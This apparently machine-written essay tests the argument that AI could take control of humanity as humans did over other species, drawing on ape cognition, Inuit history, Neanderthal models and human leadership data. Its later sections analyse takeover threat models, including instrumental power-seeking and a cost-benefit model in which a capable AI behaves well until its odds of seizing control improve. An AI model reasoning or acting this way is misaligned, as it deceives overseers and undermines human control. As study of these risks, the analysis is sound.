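If humans simply have better all-purpose brains, even small children should outdo apes at every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

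| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees did better than children at using a stick to reach a reward and at adding quantities. They conclude that humans are born with special skills for learning from others, rather than a general cognitive advantage, and use those skills to acquire all their others.

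The result is good evidence that the human advantage is uneven in early childhood, but weaker evidence about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children matched them while still having most of their growing up to do. Part of the later human lead in physical reasoning could therefore come from continued brain maturation rather than culture. A human also ran every test, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks, although they had grown up in close contact with people.

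Children and chimpanzees also imitate differently. In experiments where an adult opens a puzzle box with some unnecessary movements, children copy all of them, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out and so get the food more efficiently. Copying everything is more useful for learning a technique with many steps whose purpose nobody can see than for opening a simple box.

### Explorers who starved where others lived

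King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, has no trees, and its winter temperatures average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there made layered clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and burned seal fat in stone lamps. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes under the snow, tethered a piece of down over the opening and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Seals use several holes, so hunters worked in teams to watch as many as they could.

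In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out for the Arctic with two well-equipped ships and three years' supply of food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised families there for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

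Franklin's men were naturally as intelligent as the Inuit and had about two years to work out how to survive. But a lack of local knowledge may not fully explain their deaths. The men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food, and 129 people needed far more seals than Amundsen's much smaller party did. Boyd and colleagues mention other expeditions that ended in the same way, but it is hard to know how typical these are because nobody has counted the stranded groups that did learn to survive. At the least, these cases show that intelligent adults can starve because they lack knowledge that every local family has.

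People also benefit from customs they cannot explain. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces poisoning from toxins in the fish. They agree on which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons, so they pass on the rule without an understanding of it.

Inventions can come about with little insight too. When hunters in West Greenland acquired guns in the early 1800s, their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak to imitate a ship's rudder, but it worked poorly. Younger hunters copied him, but their plates were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and there the plates kept the kayaks steady. Over the next 50 years, small improvements turned the plates into the modern kayak keel.

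Reasoning may still have played an important role. Reimer understood his problem and tried two solutions, and the younger hunters noticed that their accident had worked. But these cases are evidence against the idea that each useful technique began with someone who understood it.

### Skills that people lost

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland apparently could not reinvent technology they had lost, which suggests that technology does not depend mainly on individual intelligence. An epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required their possessions to go into the grave with them. Explorers who wintered with the survivors found they had no kayaks, no bows and no fishing spears of the usual Inuit kind. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled the local streams.

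The surviving Polar Inuit remembered that such tools had existed but could not recreate them. Their numbers fell until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew. Their minds had presumably not changed in those 40 years, so the case is strong evidence that knowledge can determine whether a population shrinks or grows when its intelligence stays the same.

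Tasmania is a larger and more disputed example. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia after the last ice age, and Boyd and colleagues say that its people's tools then gradually became simpler. In 2004 Henrich published a mathematical model of how isolation could have this effect. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, and in a large group somebody will probably do better than the original. The average skill changes each generation by

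change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and β measures how much their copies vary. Skill improves only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, the group needs about 620 learners to keep its skill from declining. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α nine times β, the group needs about 4,550. A population that shrinks or becomes isolated can therefore lose its difficult techniques while keeping its simple ones, even though its members are as clever as before.

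Other anthropologists doubt that this is what happened in Tasmania. Giving up a tool does no harm if people no longer need it, and the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to change what they ate and wore. Wood and skin rot, so archaeologists cannot be sure what people made in earlier periods. In some comparisons of hunter-gatherers, the number of tools depends more on the climate and the risk of hunger than on population size. The Polar Inuit are better evidence because explorers saw which tools they lacked, and the Inuit benefited when the tools returned.

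### The long wait

Large brains alone evidently did not make humans numerous. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but spent most of that time in Africa, with brief appearances in the Middle East. Neanderthals appeared in Eurasia around 400,000 years ago, and most estimates put their total population between 5,000 and 70,000. Estimates for *Homo sapiens* in Eurasia late in the last ice age range from a few thousand to millions, compared with more than eight billion people worldwide today.

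Archaeologists have long debated the delay between the first people with modern bodies and the first clear signs of modern behaviour. A 2011 paper by Kim Sterelny, listed on Inhabiting the Anthropocene, addresses this delay. Cumulative culture is a natural explanation, since knowledge takes time to build up and small groups keep losing it. The unstable climate of the ice age may also have prevented farming. But the mice with a human language gene suggest that minds can improve without a change in brain size, so human minds could have improved in this way during the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence against brain size than against intelligence as the explanation for human dominance.

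Early humans were few, but they could displace or destroy other species well before they could control them the way farmers control cattle. Hominins may have been driving large carnivores out of East Africa long before *Homo sapiens* existed, and people with stone tools probably helped to wipe out many of the largest land mammals.

### Neanderthals

The closest thing to a test of these explanations is the meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals, another human species with brains of about the same size. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in the Middle East and Europe for perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 years. Researchers disagree about why they disappeared, and some of their explanations do not require modern humans to have had any advantage.

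Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, start from a standard equation for two competing species. For Neanderthals, its basic form is

growth rate = r × [1 − (N + b × M) ÷ K]

Here N is the number of Neanderthals, M the number of modern humans, r the rate at which Neanderthals multiply when food is plentiful, and K the number the land can support. The value of b is 1 if the two species need exactly the same things and 0 if they don't compete. Gilpin and colleagues also give each species a level of culture, which depends on its population size and affects how well it competes.

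Even the basic equation shows how an advantage of only 20% can lead to complete displacement. Suppose that the land can support 10,000 Neanderthals or, because of better tools, 12,000 modern humans, and that b is 0.9 in both directions. If a few modern humans arrive among 10,000 Neanderthals, they can multiply, because 0.9 × 10,000 is less than 12,000. Once there are 12,000 modern humans, the Neanderthals decline to extinction, because 0.9 × 12,000 is more than 10,000. If b were 0.5, both species would survive.

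When Gilpin and colleagues' model includes culture, a smaller group with a more advanced culture can displace a larger one, according to Stanford Bio-X. Neither species has to be more intelligent. But the model assumes the difference in culture, so it cannot explain how that difference arose. One possible source, which Gilpin and colleagues also consider, is a difference in learning ability.

Marcus Feldman, who worked on that model, helped develop a rival a year later. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assume that the two species were equally good at everything. In each step of their simulation, one band of people dies out at random and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes over its territory. Occasionally, a band of modern humans arrives from Africa. If no Neanderthals migrate the other way,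 modern humans always end up with all of Europe, because new bands can keep arriving even after modern humans die out there, while nothing can bring the Neanderthals back.

Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. Each newly established band of modern humans then has a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually replace all the others. After 230 such bands have established themselves, the probability that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or about 90%. The process also fits the archaeological dates under many different assumptions. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, the dates would rule it out only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years.

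Kolodny and Feldman present this as a null model, a baseline for testing other explanations. It does not show that the species were equal. It also depends on Africa having had more people, or on migration having gone mostly one way, and better technology could have caused either. Chance cannot explain how modern humans came to live in the Arctic, where no earlier human species had settled and there was nobody to replace.

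Neanderthals might have died out even without modern humans. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* that Neanderthal populations were so small that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck might have been enough to wipe them out, even if they matched modern humans in cognition and culture. Small groups of newly released birds face the same dangers. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds that Neanderthal numbers fell although the area suitable for them did not shrink, possibly because their groups had become cut off from one another and from the better land.

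Another explanation is that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) models small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities and having children with them. If newcomers supply 1% of the genes in each generation, the Neanderthal share after n generations is 0.99ⁿ. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, it is below 2%. The full model gives 10,000 to 30,000 years for almost complete replacement, again without assuming any advantage for modern humans.

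Genetic evidence confirms that modern humans and Neanderthals interbred, so absorption probably contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. It is less clear whether absorption was enough to explain it. Amadei and colleagues date the spread of modern humans through Eurasia to around 45,000 years ago and the Neanderthals' disappearance to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. That leaves only about 5,000 years for absorption, unless much of the interbreeding took place in earlier encounters, for which there is also genetic evidence.

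The Neanderthal case gives the takeover argument little support, but it does not refute it either, because any gap in intelligence between Neanderthals and modern humans was small. The most relevant point for AI is that one group can replace another without being cleverer, if it has better culture, greater numbers or a steady supply of newcomers.

### The Stone Age genius

Grace illustrates the importance of culture by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary present-day American. Fetching enough water to fill a pot could take Alice until nightfall. Bob can order drinks made on other continents, furnish his home without building anything and look up almost any fact. His power comes from the discoveries of many generations and from institutions such as banks, which let him cooperate with strangers. Alice can cooperate with other groups only at occasional gatherings.

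Grace adds that geniuses today live much like other people. Someone twice as clever as another person does not get technology twice as good, only a larger share of the technology everyone uses. Large projects also need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

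The comparison shows convincingly that differences between societies can matter far more than differences between individuals. But Alice and Bob are both human, and a chimpanzee in Bob's house could do almost nothing with his books and internet connection. Culture gives power only to those with the cognitive ability to learn it. Herrmann and colleagues found that children already far surpass apes in the skills this learning requires.

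However, copying alone is not enough. Suppose knowing the right way to find food is worth 10 units and working it out uses up 3, so people who work it out themselves gain 7. The first people to copy them gain the full 10, so copying spreads. But as more people copy other copiers, more of what they learn is out of date, because the environment keeps changing. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 70% of the time, because they then also gain 7 on average, and everyone is as well off as before anyone copied.

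Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can work things out when that is easy and copy others when it is hard. They can improve a little on what the last generation achieved. Or they can copy whoever is most successful and combine techniques from several people, for instance one hunter's bow with another's way of attaching the sinew. The last method needs hardly any understanding, only the ability to recognise success.

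Human intelligence and culture probably also strengthened each other. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that most of the abilities behind human culture exist to some degree in other species, and that they became stronger in humans because people who depended on culture needed them. If so, culture depended on intelligence but also produced much of it, which weakens any claim that intelligence came first and power followed. Intelligence still mattered, because the process would have stopped without both intelligence and culture.

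### Do cleverer people gain more power?

Comparing people within one country removes most cultural differences. It also comes closer to measuring control than most animal studies do, because politicians and chief executives make decisions that bind others. Sweden has unusually good data because the army tested nearly all young men at about age 18, long before any of them held high office.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament about 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, the average mayor scored higher than about 75% of men, and the average member of parliament higher than about 80%. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers. These gaps are larger than the slight difference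 Grace describes between politicians and the public.

Still, the cleverest people did not hold the most power. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the professions compared, and lawyers and academic social scientists also scored higher than mayors. Politicians did better on a psychologist's rating of leadership, which covered traits such as emotional stability and social maturity.

The results for business are similar. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom had run a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. The army psychologists' ratings of personality predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did.

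About 17% of the large-company chief executives came from the top 4% of men in cognitive ability. Men in that group were therefore roughly four times as likely as the average man to get such a job, but almost none did. Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, personality and height into one score. They found that, for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 other managers scored higher than the median chief executive but did not get such a job during the seven-year study.

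Intelligence therefore helps people gain power, but it is far from decisive. This tells us only a limited amount about AI because the range of human ability is narrow. The difference between an average man and a member of parliament is tiny compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Voters and company boards can also refuse to put someone they don't trust in charge, however clever that person is, while gorillas have no such say over humans.

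### A threshold

Larger brains bring other animals modest advantages at best, yet humans dominate most large animals. Both facts make sense if greater cognitive capacity changes a species' position only a little until it can support cumulative culture, and enormously after that.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that each generation keeps a share f of the skills it inherits, invents g new skills for each one it has, and adds one more from scratch. Then

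next generation's skills = (f + g) × current skills + 1

The outcome depends on whether f + g is above or below 1. The table shows the number of skills in a population that starts with none.

| f + g | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 20 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 33 | 2,610 |

If f + g is below 1, losses eventually cancel out new inventions and the number of skills levels off, but above 1 it keeps growing. A difference of about a tenth in f + g produces a 130-fold difference in the number of skills after 100 generations, but less than a threefold one after 20. A species could therefore cross the threshold and look unremarkable for a long time, as early humans did. The model also fits Bostrom's suggestion that small changes in the mind had huge consequences.

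The threshold may not depend on intelligence alone. Better memory or reasoning could raise f and g, but so could language, longer childhoods, or larger and better connected groups. The Polar Inuit lost skills without becoming less intelligent. According to *Book Review* in the newsletter Living Ideas, Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* also places the turning point at the start of cumulative cultural learning, not at some level of IQ.

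A gradual change in ability would be enough to explain human dominance. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes the ape ancestors of humans as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture for their tools. *The cultural evolution of technology* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich) notes that early human technology was not obviously more impressive than what animals build by instinct. The difference was that culture could produce useful new tools much faster than genetic evolution could.

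The main weakness of the threshold reading is that it rests on one species, and anyone can explain a single exception by placing a threshold just below it. Better evidence would come from animals close to the threshold. In 2011 Boyd and colleagues knew of no convincing case in which another species had gradually built up behaviour too complex for individuals to learn alone. In 2024, researchers reported separate experiments in which bumblebees and chimpanzees learned from trained companions a task that none had solved unaided. Such learning is one ingredient of cumulative culture, but neither experiment showed animals improving a technique over generations.

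Even if the threshold for cumulative culture is real, the contrast between humans and apes shows only what happens when one side has crossed it, not how much more intelligence helps once both sides have. Modern humans and Neanderthals both made complex tools and passed them on. When they met, any difference in intelligence was too small for researchers to separate its effects from those of culture, numbers and luck.

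## The takeover argument, premise by premise

The AI Impacts version of the second species argument leaves out both the general premise that greater cognitive capacity wins control and the premise that AI systems will want things that humans oppose. With both added, the argument has four premises.

1. Humans control other species because humans have greater cognitive capacity.
2. What held for humans holds generally, so whoever has greater cognitive capacity tends to win control.
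3. AI systems will exceed humans in the abilities that matter for control.
4. The aims of these systems will conflict with human aims.

Conclusion: AI systems will win control over humanity's future.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of being true. The chance of an AI takeover could be higher, because one could also happen in ways the argument leaves out.

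### Did cognition give humans control?

Cognition was necessary for human dominance but apparently not sufficient. Other animals seem to lack the mental abilities that let people build up knowledge over generations, but Franklin's men had those abilities and still starved. Grace concludes that an AI system no more intelligent than a person would, by itself, be about as powerful as her Stone Age genius, who had hardly any power. It would also need what a present-day person gets from society, such as stored knowledge, money, legal rights and people who will listen.

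She then weakens her own objection. Her best guess is that AI systems easily outdo people at extracting human knowledge and at coordinating, so they may be even better placed than the simple story about intelligence suggests. They start with the results of thousands of years of human culture, which early humans had to build from almost nothing. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that AI systems therefore depend on that culture, because a language model trained in 1950 would have had no internet to learn from.

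Some knowledge isn't on the internet, such as the habits people pick up by living among others and the know-how in a factory that even its owner may be unable to put into words. AI systems could probably acquire such knowledge, as well as money and legal rights, in the same ways people do, but only if people gave them the opportunity. The danger therefore remains after the first premise is corrected, but it depends more on what people allow AI systems to do and less on how intelligent the systems are.

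### Three readings of the general claim

The second premise could mean several things, and they have very different implications for AI.

| Reading | Why humans dominate | What would put AI systems in control |
|---|---|---|
| Any edge | Greater cognitive capacity usually beats other advantages, even when the lead is small | Being somewhat more capable than humans |
| Threshold | Cognition brings little control up to some point and a great deal beyond it | Crossing another threshold above the human level, if there is one |
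| Other cause | Control came mainly from something else, such as culture, cooperation, numbers or luck | Getting more of that something else than humans have |

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* favours the threshold reading but treats it as an open question whether a similar divide will separate humans from AI, and finds no good reason to be, say, 90% confident that one will. A commenter goes further and argues that AI systems can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. Humans accumulate culture and chimpanzees don't, but the commenter thinks there is nothing beyond accumulating culture, so AI systems can only do it faster.

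Speed alone might be enough, though. Another commenter imagines someone who is awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. That person would live at about a thirtieth of everyone else's speed and would probably lose track of events within a few waking days, despite being as intelligent as before.

The threshold and other-cause readings overlap. If the threshold is the ability to sustain cumulative culture, then cognition made culture possible and culture gave humans control. The readings differ more over what happens when a party that already has culture becomes smarter. On the threshold reading, this could bring another jump in power, while on the other-cause reading, extra cognition helps only as far as it brings more knowledge, allies or numbers.

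### What the animal record does to each reading

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for changing one's mind in the light of evidence:

P(reading | record) = P(reading) × P(record | reading) ÷ P(record)

P(reading) is how probable the reading seemed before considering the animal record, and P(record | reading) is how probable that record would be if the reading were true. The record is mixed. Larger-brained species often settle and persist somewhat better, but the heavier, more numerous or more disease-resistant species frequently wins contests between species.

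The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities. The calculation assumes that all three readings are equally likely at the start, and that a mixed record would be unlikely if any cognitive advantage tended to lead to dominance.

| Reading | Before | Chance of a mixed record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any edge | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 7% |
| Threshold | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 47% |
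| Other cause | 1/3 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 47% |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The any-edge reading drops from 33% to 7%. The threshold and other-cause readings stay equally likely, because both lead us to expect a mixed record among animals that are all below the threshold or all lack the other cause. Someone who started out thinking the threshold reading twice as likely as the other-cause reading would still think so.

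The 0.1 is the figure most open to dispute. Brain size is a crude measure of cognitive capacity, and competing species are often close in ability, so the record might look mixed even if any cognitive edge did tend to win. Raising the 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the any-edge reading at 22%. The result also depends on initial confidence. Someone who began 80% sure of the any-edge reading, and split the rest equally, would end at 36% using 0.1 and at 70% using 0.4. The animal record should therefore lower anyone's confidence in the any-edge reading, by an amount that depends on how much they trust the measurements.

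Many proponents of the takeover argument can give up the any-edge reading, since they expect AI's lead to become very large. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligent systems might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. Comparing red and grey squirrels reveals little about a gap that large. When a gap in nature is that wide, one side is nearly always human, which leads back to the single case the argument started from.

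Grace has a reply to the complaint that the differences we can study are too small. She is thinking of differences between people, and her example is chess, where players have Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 2,000 gives 0.99999. About 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst, while guesses at the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random range from 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. So differences between people can be large compared with the whole range of ability, yet the cleverest people don't run the world. By the rough figures Grace cites, a person with an IQ of 130 earns only $6,000 to $18,500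 a year more than someone of average IQ.

The chess figures probably exaggerate how much people differ in general ability, because the best players have practised for thousands of hours and the worst have barely started. How much skill matters also depends on the contest. It decides nearly everything in chess, where both sides begin with the same pieces and one side's gain is the other's loss, but species and people start with very unequal resources.

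Another weakness of the human case as evidence is that only a species that is both intelligent and dominant can ask why it dominates its planet. Suppose a species as intelligent as humans evolved on each of 1,000 planets. Whether nearly all of these species came to dominate or nearly all died out while still rare, those that asked the question would all find intelligence and dominance together in their own history.

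The human example therefore can't show how often intelligence leads to dominance. Studies of introduced animals are better for estimating this because they also count failures. Among human species, the failures include the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours. The selection effect is limited, though, because a rare and vulnerable species could also wonder about its place in nature, as people may well have done before they had farms. It also gives no reason to doubt that humans gained control through traps, weapons and farming.

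### Will AI exceed humans in the abilities that matter?

The animal evidence suggests caution about the phrase "more intelligent than humans", though it has no bearing on how capable AI will become. The phrase implies that mice, people and machines can all be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls this the linear model and rejects it. It argues that even the most capable AI systems should be expected to fail sometimes at tasks that look easy, and that such failures don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. Songbirds provide a small parallel, since the species that were best at solving problems were not clearly better at learning or self-control.

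This makes the premise harder both to establish and to refute. To win control, an AI system only has to beat people at things such as planning, research, persuasion and coordination. A system that makes silly mistakes in other areas could still be better at strategy than people are.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many now expect this within a decade, and that a few people think general AI is already here. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

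That matters because gaining control over a society is about as open-ended as a task can be. However, the result applies only to particular models in 2026 and doesn't establish a limit. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat the tests as the models improve.

Grace argues that AI systems acting on their own should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, not with unaided people. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have similar tools, the gap may stay small, especially for large, slow decisions, where the time spent consulting a tool matters little.

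A reader replied in the comments on her essay that if an AI system is better than a person, two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one. That follows only if the person contributes nothing that the second system lacks. People may contribute legal authority or the trust of other people, but these advantages come from their position in society, and society could extend them to AI systems too.

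Some tasks may also leave little room to improve on human performance. No machine can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and it may never be possible to predict the weather much further ahead than we do now. In a contest, however, only the difference between the two sides counts. Control is usually a contest, so AI is less likely to reach such a limit there than in most other tasks.

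### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Even a far more capable AI system would be no threat if it had no reason to take control. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that it wouldn't have one. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never had to evolve one, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

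Zador and LeCun infer from examples such as elephants that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates.

Elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting rank. But rank among elephants holds within one species, whereas the takeover argument is about control over another group, which doesn't require a desire for dominance. Farmers control cattle because they want beef and milk. The early hominins that may have displaced Africa's large carnivores probably just wanted meat.

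*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a fuller evolutionary argument. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, or it dies. Evolution has therefore given animals preferences that lead them to reject harmful things before those things kill them. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids a poison that might have killed it. Language models have no such process to maintain. They produce text for people, and their goals come from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that they lack any drive for self-preservation, dominance or competition over resources.

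This is a convincing account of where animals' drives come from, but it doesn't rule out other sources. Heylighen says that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. That text also contains much ambition and self-preservation, so a model could absorb those too. A prompt can also give a system a goal so large that pursuing it brings the system into conflict with people.

The best-known reply is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system can have a reason to seek it without any drive to do so. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defends it against two objections. The first, from Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power may not serve a goal better than a moderate amount, and that seizing it has drawbacks. The paper replies that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior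 to humans, and that while a goal like "have fun tonight" doesn't require much power, some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", have no natural stopping point.

The second objection is that a real AI system may be a bundle of habits built up by training, with no single goal to maximise. Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could work out the best action for any realistic goal, because too many things can happen in the real world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an imperfectly rational system can still respond to incentives. Many people seek power, for example, even though they can't calculate the best action either. If seeking power helped a system succeed in training, it may become one of the system's habits, and any system worth calling general would be able to plan.

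Grace grants that taking over the universe would in theory help with nearly any goal, including her own wish for a good romance. But it is so expensive and difficult that for almost any human goal the idea is laughable. Whether it would be laughable for an AI system depends on its chances. Suppose that a takeover would gain the system G, that a failed attempt would cost it L, and that it succeeds with probability p. An attempt is worthwhile only if

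p × G > (1 − p) × L

which means that p must exceed L ÷ (G + L). If failure costs five times as much as success gains, the system needs a better than 83% chance. A cautious system might thus behave well for years and then stop, without any change in its goals, because its chances had improved. The fourth premise is therefore not independent of the third. The more capable AI systems become, the less their restraint up to that point tells us.

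Whether a goal gives a system reason to gather resources also depends on its time horizon. Someone trying to win a timed chess game doesn't stop to earn money for a better coach. Grace doubts that companies will have much reason to build systems with goals a century ahead. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), identifies this as a weak spot in the book. The book assumes, with little argument, that nobody can soon build superintelligence without also giving it the ability to develop long-term goals.

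Yudkowsky and Soares offer part of an argument in the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, which divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. They think a superintelligence that only predicts is unrealistic, because predicting well requires planning. To predict how matter behaves, a system may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and get them. But a plan to get magnets ends with the experiment, so lasting goals would need further explanation.

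The same distinction gives them a reason to expect conflicting aims. Predictions can be scored objectively by taking the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Suppose that rain has an 80% chance. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 on average. One who says 99% scores −0.93, and one who says 50% scores −0.69. The forecast that matches the true chance scores highest, so training pushes all good predictors towards the same answers. Nothing comparable pushes good planners towards the same goals, so two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides.

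Grace is more hopeful that AI systems will learn human values closely enough. She points out that image generators almost never leave the nose off a face. But drawing a realistic face and knowing what people value are both matters of prediction, and a system could predict perfectly what people want and still pursue something else. The fourth premise depends in large part on whether training can reliably make a system pursue human values, not just know them, and studies of animals can't settle that.

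### Would conflict end in AI control?

This last step also relies on the general claim, often without citing animal evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system would be more powerful than humanity, and then assume that the AI they discuss is more powerful. Their argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that such a system would want control than to the claim that it could get it.

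Grace separates two ideas that are easy to confuse: that whoever has more control now will tend to have even more later, and that whoever is more intelligent will gain control over time, even from a weaker position. Humans start with nearly all the money, property and legal rights, so the takeover argument depends on the second idea, which Grace doubts.

The second idea could still be right if intelligence makes a party's resources grow faster. If humans start with h times the resources of AI systems, the systems catch up after

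years = ln h ÷ ln(AI growth ÷ human growth)

with growth written as a yearly multiplier. Suppose that h is 1,000 and that human resources grow by 3% a year. AI systems whose resources grow by 30% a year catch up in about 30 years, but at 5% they need about 360. If everything they earn goes to their owners, as Grace expects at first, they never catch up. The model ignores theft and deception, which might be a faster route. But it shows why a lead in intelligence could overcome an enormous head start in one society and achieve nothing in another.

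Many conflicts also don't reward intelligence as directly as chess does. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle disputes without a serious fight. Two animals want something worth V. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury, so each gains (V − C) ÷ 2 on average. An animal that backs down gets nothing.

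If V is 4 and C is 10, fighting an opponent that is certain to fight brings −3, so a rational animal backs down. A stupid animal that always fights can therefore beat a clever one that weighs the consequences. But this depends on injury being serious for both sides. If C is only 2 for the cleverer party, because it has better weapons or little to lose, fighting brings +1 and it has no reason to back down. The game is therefore most reassuring about AI systems that people can still hurt. A clever party can also commit itself to fighting, if it can make its opponent believe the commitment.

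Corporations are Grace's most awkward counterexample to the takeover argument. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and have aims that don't fully match humanity's, so the argument seems to apply to them too. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to take control of humanity's future. Defenders of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or report crimes. That is a good answer, but it means that intelligence and conflicting aims aren't enough for a takeover. The argument also needs the premise that AI systems could act without human cooperation.

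In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would transform society by itself. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will still take years unless people reform them. They also reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations. The animal record gives this view some support, since other advantages often outweighed cognition.

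But the obstacles they describe mostly slow down those who follow the rules. A company must run trials before it can sell a drug, but an AI system trying to seize power would ignore such requirements. It would still face physical delays and need people or machines to act for it. Kapoor and colleagues also treat the risks as real. They want many kinds of defence, including making AI systems share human aims, and consider society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected of these.

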